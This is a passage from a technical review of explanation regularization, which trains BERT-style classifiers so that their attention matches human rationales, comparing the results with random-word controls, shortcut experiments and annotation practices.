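In the control, a program counts the marked words in each training text and picks the same number at random, from the unmarked words where possible. If an annotator marked "dull" in "The plot is dull", the program might pick "plot". In short texts with more marked than unmarked words, it picks all the unmarked ones. The rest of the training stays the same, so a gain that random words also produce cannot depend on the annotators' judgement.

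When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, their NLI models did worse than models trained on labels alone. This test is close to the random-word baseline that Herrewijnen and colleagues later called unexplored.

The new experiments used BERT and DeBERTa, with top-layer attention as the guided attribution. The training data were IMDb reviews, SST snippets, HateXplain posts and VAST, a set of newspaper readers' comments for or against a topic. The researchers trained on 100, 200 and 500 examples and on each full dataset, with three seeds per model. They compared five explanation losses: absolute error, squared error, KL divergence, order loss and attention mass, which adds up the attention on unmarked words. For each combination of explanation loss and dataset size, they balanced the classification and explanation losses and then searched for the best λ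 and learning rate.

### Scores on new datasets

The next table gives BERT's macro F1 on unseen datasets. Each figure averages the published scores over two to four test sets and, for ER, over the five losses. The sentiment test sets are Yelp reviews, consumer product reviews and two sets of sentences that are hard for models to classify.

| Trained on | Words used for guidance | 100 examples | 200 | 500 | All |
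|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | None | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| | Human | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| | Random | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| SST | None | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Human | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| | Random | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| HateXplain | None | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| | Human | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| | Random | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
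| VAST | None | 0.32 | 0.39 | – | 0.39 |
| | Human | 0.36 | 0.41 | – | 0.40 |
| | Random | 0.34 | 0.39 | – | 0.41 |

With all the training data, human and random words score about the same on every task, and both score close to labels alone. With less data, ER improves sentiment scores by a large margin, but random words produce most of that gain. Across the 40 sentiment comparisons between human and random words, human words score higher in 21, random words score higher in 17, and two are ties.

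The averages hide large differences in both directions. With 100 IMDb reviews, human words score 0.66 and random words 0.43 under squared error, but under order loss human words score 0.41 and random words 0.53. The results show only that neither wins consistently, not that the two are equally good in any given setting.

The hate speech and stance results are less informative. With 500 posts or fewer, ER made the hate speech models worse, whichever words it used. The stance models scored around 0.4 on a choice between two labels, so they had learned little that carried over to new texts. The stance models' settings also came from a search that used only 22 development texts.

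The near-tie between human and random rationales is less surprising given how Herrewijnen and colleagues turned marked words into attention targets. Their softmax gives unmarked words some attention too, so for an IMDb review of average length, the human and random targets agree on about 90% of the attention. Both mostly train the classifier to spread its attention evenly. Stacey and colleagues' targets gave unmarked words no attention, so shuffling changed those targets far more, which may be why shuffling did harm.

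The overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. Attention mass and order loss use the marks directly, so human and random words give the model quite different training targets. Human words had no consistent advantage with these losses either. Averaged over the two, with 500 examples, human words score 0.76 on IMDb, against 0.75 for random words, and 0.71 on SST, against 0.76.

### How much did ER add?

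The evidence that ER improves on training with labels alone is weaker than the evidence that human and random words work about equally well. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that ER helped most with 100 or 200 examples. The OOD scores for SST fit this, with a gain of 0.30 at 200 examples, but the largest gain on IMDb, about 0.20, came at 500.

In both cases, the search had chosen a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the unregularized model, the highest it allowed, and all the ER models had lower rates. The unregularized model's score of 0.36 on SST shows that it had learned almost nothing, since giving every text the same label scores 0.33 when both labels are equally common. On IMDb, its scores had standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.24 between seeds, so some of those runs probably failed as well. With 100 SST snippets, the search chose a rate of 10⁻⁷ for the unregularized model, which is too low for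 it to learn much in 35 training steps.

A better-tuned baseline might therefore remove much of the gain. But the learning rate may not explain the whole gain, because ER with absolute error learned well from 200 SST snippets at 9 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly below the rate at which the unregularized model failed.

Most of the evidence comes from BERT because many of the DeBERTa figures look like copies. On the unseen datasets for SST and VAST, DeBERTa's rows for human and random words match in nearly every cell, including the standard deviations. The BERT tables also contain errors. BERT's in-distribution results for SST and HateXplain are identical, though one dataset contains film-review snippets and the other contains social network posts. In BERT's OOD results for SST, every human-rationale score has a reported standard deviation of zero. Scores from three seeds are very unlikely to be that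 close, so a meaningful significance test isn't possible.

One DeBERTa result seems free of this problem and goes against ER. With all the IMDb reviews, the average OOD score fell from 0.78 with labels alone to 0.65 with human words and 0.64 with random ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this loss in a footnote.

### What the SHAP explanations showed

The researchers used SHAP to check whether ER had changed which words the classifiers relied on. SHAP hides different combinations of words and estimates each word's influence from how much its presence changes the output on average. They ran it on 100 test texts per dataset (21 for stance) and used AUC to measure how well the estimates agreed with the human rationales.

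In general, SHAP agreement did not follow the changes in attention. For BERT trained on all the IMDb reviews, SHAP agreement was 0.61 with labels alone, 0.58 to 0.62 with human words and 0.60 to 0.62 with random words. This is a fairly weak test, since agreement for the guided attention rose only from 0.64 to at most 0.70.

DeBERTa trained on all of HateXplain is an exception. Under attention mass, SHAP agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.75 with human rationales and to 0.74 with random words. The program picked random words that avoided the words the annotators had marked where it could, so the annotators' choices probably weren't what caused the increase.

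### Does the explanation loss act as noise?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the explanation loss helps by adding noise to training. Noise can prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. They cite Bishop's 1995 proof that adding small random noise to a network's inputs has much the same effect as penalising abrupt changes in its output.

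To test the idea, they trained models on texts with shuffled labels. These data have no general pattern to learn, so a model can reduce its training loss only by memorising. With labels alone, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Neither model overfit when they added an explanation loss, and the curves for human and random words looked much alike.

The test supports the claim that the explanation loss hinders memorising, whichever words it uses. It doesn't show that this is why ER raised scores when the labels were real. A model that gives nearly every SST snippet the same label has probably learned too little, not memorised too much. And with 200 texts, batches of 16 and five passes through the data, training ends after 65 steps, before overfitting began in the shuffled test. (This is only suggestive, because a model needs fewer steps to memorise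 a smaller dataset.)

The test also doesn't show that noise is the cause. In Bishop's analysis, the noise changes each time the network sees an example, but a human rationale stays the same, so it works more like a fixed constraint that competes with the label loss. Any competing loss might slow memorising, and so might a lower learning rate. If the shuffled test used the tuned settings, DeBERTa's learning rate with ER was at most half the unregularized model's.

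If ER generally prevented overfitting, it should help on most tasks. Kamp and colleagues trained four models on 14 tasks with and without attention guidance. Averaged over three runs, guidance improved BERT on 6 tasks, GPT-Neo on 6, Pythia on 7 and ModernBERT on 8. That is 27 improvements in 56 comparisons, about what chance would give. Guidance also didn't reliably make models trained with different seeds agree more often on the same texts, though one might expect it to if it made training steadier.

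### Gains without human rationales

In *BERT, but Better*, Pieke (2023) tested another alternative to human rationales by reversing them, so that training pulled attention towards every word that annotators had left unmarked. Training used up to 1,200 IMDb reviews, and the OOD tests used beer reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews.

With 200 or fewer training reviews, human and reversed rationales both gave much higher accuracy than labels alone. With about 400 or more, the difference largely disappeared. The next table shows accuracy with all 1,200 reviews, averaged over six seeds.

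| Training | IMDb (ID) | Yelp | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 82.8 | 95.0 | 65.0 |
| Human rationales | 84.6 | 96.0 | 65.6 |
| Reversed rationales | 86.0 | 95.1 | 63.8 |

Reversed rationales gave the best accuracy on IMDb, although attention had moved away from the words people had marked. The AUC between attention and the human rationales was 0.35 with reversed rationales, compared with 0.66 when training on labels alone and 0.77 with human rationales.

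Human rationales did better than reversed ones on both new datasets. Welch's formula gives *t* = 2.5 for Yelp and 2.4 for beer reviews, just above the two-sided significance threshold of about 2.3, so the choice of words may have mattered slightly here. But on the beer reviews, reversed rationales led to a higher F1 score, which measures how well a model finds positive reviews (0.696 against 0.689, *t* = 2.7).

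Pieke chose the learning rate from three values, all in the usual range, so the weak baseline with few reviews doesn't have the same explanation as in the later study. The comparison still favours ER somewhat, because the search covered 60 combinations of settings for each kind of ER and only three for labels alone.

Annotators mark only about 6% of an average IMDb review, so a reversed rationale asks the model to spread its attention almost evenly over the text. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, encourage this spread directly. They wanted to stop hate speech classifiers from relying on single words such as "girl", without having to list those words beforehand. Their method rewards the entropy of each token's attention:

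*H_i = −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij*

Here *a_ij* is the attention that token *i* pays to token *j*, averaged over heads and smoothed with a softmax. Entropy is highest when attention is even. With four words, perfectly even weights give ln 4, or 1.39. Training subtracts a multiple of the average entropy in each layer from the label loss, so spreading attention lowers the total:

*L = L_task − α · Σ_l H_l*

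They tested BERT on template sentences in which each group name appears equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. With an English dataset of misogynistic language, the AUC on sentences naming a given group, averaged over the groups, rose from 71.0 to 80.1. F1 on ordinary test texts rose from 69.6 to 70.9. The method of Kennedy and colleagues, which penalises listed group names, reached an AUC of 78.1 when its list included the names and 68.6 when names were missing from the list.

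The other results are less convincing. On a second English dataset, F1 rose from 64.7 to 83.1, but 88% of the test tweets are hateful, and a classifier that labeled every tweet hateful would score 82.8. AUC on the templates also rose, from 69.4 to 74.3. Labeling more texts hateful cannot explain this gain, because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the texts. On an Italian dataset, AUC on the templates stayed below 50, no better than chance.

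Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried an entropy loss and found it about as good as labels alone, but they applied it only to the classification token in the top layer. Their loss may also have concentrated attention instead of spreading it. A loss that rewards entropy is negative, and their balancing step divides the label loss by it, which gives a negative multiplier. Multiplying the entropy loss by this number makes it positive, so training would reduce entropy. Their published multipliers for this loss are all negative or round to zero, which fits this explanation. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the method.

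### The planted punctuation

In their last experiment, Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a shortcut in 500 IMDb reviews. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of the reviews, changing all full stops, question marks and exclamation marks to exclamation marks in positive reviews and to question marks in negative ones. This linked punctuation to the label without changing the sentiment.

They then tested each model on three versions of the test reviews: one with the same planted cue, one with the cue reversed, and a clean one with the original punctuation. With the cue intact, every BERT model scored at least 0.99. When 25% of the training reviews were altered, all the BERT models also did well on clean text. The table gives their macro F1 on clean text when the percentage was higher.

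| Loss | 50% altered, human | 50% altered, random | 75% altered, human | 75% altered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Absolute error | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Squared error | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Order loss | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The unregularized model scored 0.83 with half the reviews altered and 0.55 with three quarters altered. With three quarters altered, human rationales beat both random words and labels alone under four of the five losses, often by a wide margin, but random words did as well as human rationales under order loss.

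The published deviations for clean text always equal those for text with the cue intact and are probably copies, so they cannot be used to confirm these differences. But such large gaps under three different losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

On reversed punctuation, however, human rationales barely helped. When 75% of the reviews were altered, BERT with squared error got almost every review wrong, scoring 0.01 with human rationales and 0.00 with either random words or labels alone.

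A classifier can score 0.83 on clean text and 0.01 on reversed text if it has learned to recognise sentiment but still gives punctuation more weight. Suppose that in a positive review, exclamation marks add 5 points towards a positive label and the wording adds 2. In a clean review, the 2 points from the wording are enough for the right answer. If question marks replace the exclamation marks, the total is −5 + 2 = −3, and the answer is wrong. A classifier that had learned only the punctuation would score around chance on clean text. Human rationales apparently taught BERT to use the wording as well, but it still relied more on the punctuation.

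Human rationales helped more when the shortcut was weaker or the penalty was stronger. With 25% of the reviews altered, training with squared error gave a score of 0.27 on reversed text with human rationales and 0.09 with random words. With half the reviews altered, raising the penalty weight λ improved the score on reversed text when training used human rationales.

DeBERTa was less vulnerable to the shortcut. With 75% of the reviews altered, it still scored 0.88 on clean text without ER. On reversed text, it scored 0.05 when trained on labels alone. ER with absolute error raised this to 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with human rationales, so random words produced almost half the gain, though all three scores are worse than guessing. The reported standard deviation of the human-rationale score is 0.24, which gives *t* = 1.2 for its lead over random words, well short of significance. That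 deviation may be wrong, since the same figure appears at all three levels of alteration. Under squared error, DeBERTa's scores for human rationales and random words are identical at every level, so those rows can't be used as evidence for either.

The control in this experiment wasn't entirely random, because the researchers also excluded the planted marks from it. Neither kind of target favoured the marks, so the advantage of human rationales probably came from the words they contained. Someone who didn't know about the shortcut could not have excluded the marks, but the exclusion probably made little difference, since a random choice would have picked only about 7% of them.

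For BERT with squared error and 75% of the reviews altered, human rationales raised the score on clean text from 0.55 to 0.83 and the AUC for attention from 0.49 to 0.69, but the AUC for SHAP rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. The AUC measures agreement with the rationales, which may be too coarse to detect such a change. If 20 of the 456 tokens outside the human rationale in an average review are planted marks, moving them all from the top of SHAP's ranking to the bottom adds only about 0.04 to the AUC. The unchanged SHAP scores on ordinary data are therefore weak evidence that ER left the classifiers' decisions unchanged.

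## Under which kinds of shift should matching human rationales help?

Human rationales clearly beat random words only when Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a strong shortcut in the training reviews. That experiment met four conditions under which ER should improve accuracy on new data:

1. A classifier trained on labels alone relies on a shortcut.
2. The shortcut lies outside the marked words.
3. The shortcut stops working in the new data.
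4. The marked words carry enough information to decide the label, in the new data as well as the old.

Two small calculations show how much depends on these conditions.

### One strong shortcut

Suppose every film review in a training set names the studio, and the studio's name alone predicts the label correctly 97% of the time. Annotators mark a word such as "dull" or "superb", which predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. In reviews from ten years later, the studio's name has an accuracy of only 50%, but the marked word's accuracy is still 90%.

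If the two cues make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 12.4% of the training reviews. The studio is right and the marked word wrong in 9.7% of all training reviews (0.97 × 0.10), and the reverse is true in 2.7% (0.03 × 0.90). A classifier trained on labels therefore does best by following the studio whenever the two disagree, which gives it 97% accuracy on familiar reviews and 50% on later ones. If ER makes it follow the marked word instead, it scores 90% on both, losing 7 points on familiar reviews and gaining 40 on later ones. This raises overall accuracy if more than about 15% of the reviews it will classify are of the later kind.

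In this example, accuracy on familiar reviews falls. It would stay flat, as it did for sentiment in ER-Test, only if the studio's name had been right about 90% of the time in training, no more often than the marked word. For matching rationales to help on later reviews, the studio's name must also be right less often there than the marked word. If the name were still right for 92% of those reviews, following the marked word would lose 2 points there too.

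### Three useful words

Now suppose there is no shortcut. Each review contains three words that bear on its label, one about the plot, one about the acting and one about the ending. Each gives the right label 80% of the time in every kind of review, and their mistakes are independent. A classifier that goes by the majority is right when all three words are right or when exactly two are:

*0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896*

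If the annotator marked only the word about the plot, and ER makes the classifier rely on that word alone, accuracy drops from 89.6% to 80% in every domain. The models that Ferreira and colleagues constrained with rollout guidance relied most on marked words, and they also lost accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews.

Real data probably fall between these two cases, with some unmarked words that stop predicting the label and others that don't. In the next table, the marked word stays at 80% and the two unmarked ones change.

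| Unmarked words in the new data | Majority vote | Marked word alone | Gain from using it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both still right 80% of the time | 89.6 | 80 | −9.6 |
| One falls to 50% | 80.0 | 80 | 0 |
| One falls to 20% | 70.4 | 80 | 9.6 |
| Both fall to 50% | 65.0 | 80 | 15.0 |

When one of the two unmarked words becomes useless, a classifier that relies on the marked word does only as well as one that also uses the unmarked words, and it still scores 9.6 points lower on familiar reviews. ER helps here only if most of the unmarked evidence becomes useless or some of it becomes misleading.

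These calculations treat reliance as all or nothing, but ER can also raise a marked word's weight slightly. In a vote among three words of equal weight, raising the marked word's weight changes no decision until it exceeds the combined weight of the other two. As the explanation loss gets stronger, accuracy could therefore stay the same on every dataset and then change suddenly.

### Shortcuts that reverse and shortcuts that disappear

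A change of subject often removes a shortcut instead of reversing it. For example, a classifier that relied on the film studio's name in training may still have learned that "dull" is negative. Restaurant reviews don't name film studios, so the classifier would rely on "dull" instead and get 90% right without ER. ER would then help only if training on labels had taught the classifier too little about that word. Edited film reviews that keep the studio names but break their link to the label are therefore probably better tests of the hypothesis than Yelp or Amazon reviews.

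Other shifts make the marked words less reliable. If the marked word in the studio example predicted the label correctly only 60% of the time in the later reviews, following it would gain 10 points instead of 40. A new dataset may also define the label differently. If its annotators count rude posts as hate speech and the original annotators did not, the original rationales do not contain the reasons for the new labels.

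Human rationales can also include shortcut words, as hate speech rationales often include group names. Training a classifier to match those rationales could then strengthen its reliance on the shortcut.

The closest real match to the four conditions comes from argument mining, in which a classifier decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Kamp and colleagues note that these classifiers tend to overfit to the vocabulary of their training topics. They used as rationales the passages that annotators of an existing dataset had identified as arguments, so the marked words determine the label by definition. They trained on about 4,000 sentences and compared F1 with and without attention guidance. Guidance raised BERT's F1 by 14% on new topics, which would take a score of 60 to about 68, but by only 1% on the training topics.

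The conditions predict this pattern, and the improvement was BERT's largest on any of the 14 tasks. But the argument passages cover 41% of the words on average and probably include many topic words, so guidance cannot have excluded the shortcut completely. The experiment also had no random-word control, so it is unclear whether the annotators' choices caused the gain.

### What annotators mark

The instructions given to annotators partly determine whether the words they mark carry enough information. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) compares the questions researchers have asked annotators. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words and phrases, and told annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim plot summaries. Sen and colleagues, also working on sentiment, asked for all the words that reflect it.

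In a review that criticises the plot, the acting and the ending, an annotator following the first set of instructions might mark only one criticism, while one following the second should mark all three. ER treats either set of marks as complete. If only one criticism is marked, the explanation loss discourages reliance on two useful words, which is how the three-word classifier lost 9.6 points. Marking all three avoids this problem.

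Annotators also disagree when given the same instructions. Kamp and colleagues made two versions of the hate speech dataset HateXplain, one marking every word that any annotator had highlighted and the other marking only the words that all of them had highlighted. ER mostly worked better with the inclusive version, which gave Pythia and ModernBERT their largest improvements on any task. The strict version gave BERT its worst result. These results are in-distribution, but they agree with Carton and colleagues' finding that missing words usually do more harm than extra ones.

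Texts with some labels may contain nothing for annotators to mark as a rationale. Tan gives the example of detecting personal attacks, where a comment is harmless because it contains no attack. Researchers have to decide how the explanation loss should treat such texts. Mathew and colleagues spread the attention target evenly over normal posts. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* instead applies the loss only to offensive and hateful posts that have rationales, and leaves attention on normal posts unconstrained. The rationales then include no harmless uses of a group name, so the classifier has to learn such uses from the labels.

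Even a complete set of marked words is only evidence, in Tan's terms, because it does not explain how the words lead to the label. Tan's example is the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The evidence is two sentences: one introduces the album, and the other reads "It was released on July 1, 1997". Marking them does not show that "it" means the album, so the reader has to work that out. Similarly, an annotator can mark "wanted to love" in a negative review, but the marks do not show that "wanted to" reverses the meaning of "love". ER can direct a classifier to the right words, but the classifier still has to learn from the labels how those words combine.

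Tan also questions whether people know their own reasons. Psychologists have found that people can be quite wrong about how they reached a judgement, and that they may cite legitimate factors to justify a preference that depended on race. The problem is worse when the label comes from outside the annotator's judgement, as when a classifier predicts which messages will become popular. People may not know which words matter in such a task, but they can still produce explanations, as they can for wrong labels. Sentiment is a more favourable case because the label records how a reader understands the text.

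### Can a developer check whether the marked words are enough?

Kamp and colleagues tested a possible check called sufficiency, which compares the classifier's confidence in the correct label when it sees the whole text and when it sees only the marked words:

*sufficiency = p(label | whole text) − p(label | marked words)*

A sufficiency score near zero means that the model is about as confident with the marked words alone as with the full text. If sufficiency measured how informative a rationale is, ER should help most on tasks with low scores. Across six tasks, the correlation for BERT was in that direction (−0.49), but with so few tasks it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). The other models had weak correlations or none.

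For single texts, classifiers were more often right on those with high scores, the opposite of the expected result. The formula may partly explain this, because a high score requires high confidence in the correct label on the whole text, and a classifier with that confidence usually gives the correct answer.

Shortcuts make the check even less useful. Suppose the classifier in the studio example had learned only the studio's name. Without that name, its confidence would fall from about 0.97 to 0.5, so the marked word would look uninformative even though it gives the right label 90% of the time. Kamp and colleagues also make the general point that a model relying on shortcuts can score high even when the rationales are informative. Someone using the check would therefore decide against ER in the situation where it should help most.

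### Can the model use the information?

A rationale may contain the right information in a form that the model cannot use. Hase and Bansal studied this with an artificial task in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021). Each input is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one number, say 80, appears more often than another, say 40. The list also contains a distracting pair, say 17 and 27. An index number at the start of the list determines the four numbers, and a second number determines which pair decides the label.

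Their method, which is not ER, retrieves explanations of similar training examples and adds them to the input of RoBERTa, an encoder like BERT. Each explanation gives the index and the four numbers. With 5,000 training examples spread over 500 index numbers, accuracy was about 62% without explanations and above 98% with them. Increasing the training set to 50,000 examples without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%. Explanations can thus help more than a tenfold increase in data when they supply information that is hard to infer from the labels.

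Hase and Bansal then tested whether explanations could stop the model from relying on a shortcut. They made the distracting pair agree with the relevant pair in every training example, but in only half of the test examples. Accuracy stayed at about 75% when the explanation named only the relevant pair. A classifier can reach that score by treating either pair as evidence, which gives the right answer whenever the pairs agree and half the time when they don't. Naming only the relevant pair also failed when the pairs agreed in just half of the training examples. Accuracy passed 99% only with that training data and an explanation that listed all four numbers.

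A person would read the two named numbers as an instruction to count them, but the model received them as two more numbers at the end of a list and had not learned in training what they meant. ER avoids this problem because the explanation loss acts directly on the attributions, so the model does not have to interpret the rationale. However, a model can satisfy a loss on top-layer attention without changing its decisions.

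Hase and Bansal found no significant gain from the retrieval method on real text. They tested it on e-SNLI and on two datasets for relation extraction, which means identifying how two people or things in a sentence are related, for example as spouses. With all the e-SNLI training data, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. On one of the relation datasets, increasing the training data from 5,000 to 10,000 sentences added 1.3 points. These tests were in-distribution and used written explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about ER.

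### Do stronger models have less to gain?

Hase and Bansal suggest that these results arise because pretrained models already know a lot, and an explanation helps only if it lets the model infer something better than it could from the text alone. They expect explanations to supply less missing knowledge as models improve. But they also expect better models to interpret explanations more skilfully, which would make explanations more useful. This second effect should matter less for ER, which does not require the model to interpret explanations.

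The studio example also suggests that a stronger encoder may gain less. If it relied less on the studio's name and already scored 80% on the later reviews, following the marked word would add 10 points instead of 40. DeBERTa's gains were indeed generally smaller than BERT's. In argument mining, guidance raised BERT's F1 on new topics but not ModernBERT's, a more recent encoder. However, these encoders also differ in design and training text, and a ratio of F1 scores does not show which one started higher.

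A stronger model may also be better at finding subtle shortcuts, so ER could still help by correcting its reliance on them. Even DeBERTa relied on the planted punctuation when most of the training reviews contained it.

### Decoder language models

Most experiments on ER use encoders, in which every token can draw on the words both before and after it. Most large language models are decoders, in which each token can draw only on what came earlier. Kamp and colleagues included two small decoders, Pythia (160 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million). They fine-tuned each as a classifier and added a cross-entropy loss between the last layer's attention weights and the rationale's zeros and ones.

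Neither decoder, Pythia or GPT-Neo, benefited in argument mining, on the training topics or on new ones. Pythia's result on the training topics was its worst across all 14 tasks. On the other tasks, GPT-Neo never improved by more than 4%. To check whether improvements were consistent, Kamp and colleagues repeatedly resampled the three runs of each model. Among tasks where the average score rose, the rise was consistent on five of six for BERT, three of seven for Pythia, two of eight for ModernBERT and none of six for GPT-Neo. Resampling cannot account for bad results that didn't occur in those three runs, so even the consistent gains are uncertain.

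Kamp and colleagues had expected attention guidance to work less well for decoders because of their left-to-right attention. An early token cannot attend to a marked word that comes later, which may make part of the target impossible to match. The settings may also have favoured some models over others. The researchers weighted the two losses equally throughout, although the best weight varies greatly between losses and datasets, and they mostly kept default values for the other settings.

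These results provide little evidence about decoders with billions of parameters. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no other test that trained a decoder's attention or attributions to match human rationales and measured accuracy on new data, though one may exist. The closest work that Kamp and colleagues cite is by Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter decoder Llama 2 with losses on its attention. Those losses rewarded explanations for properties such as sufficiency, not for matching human rationales.
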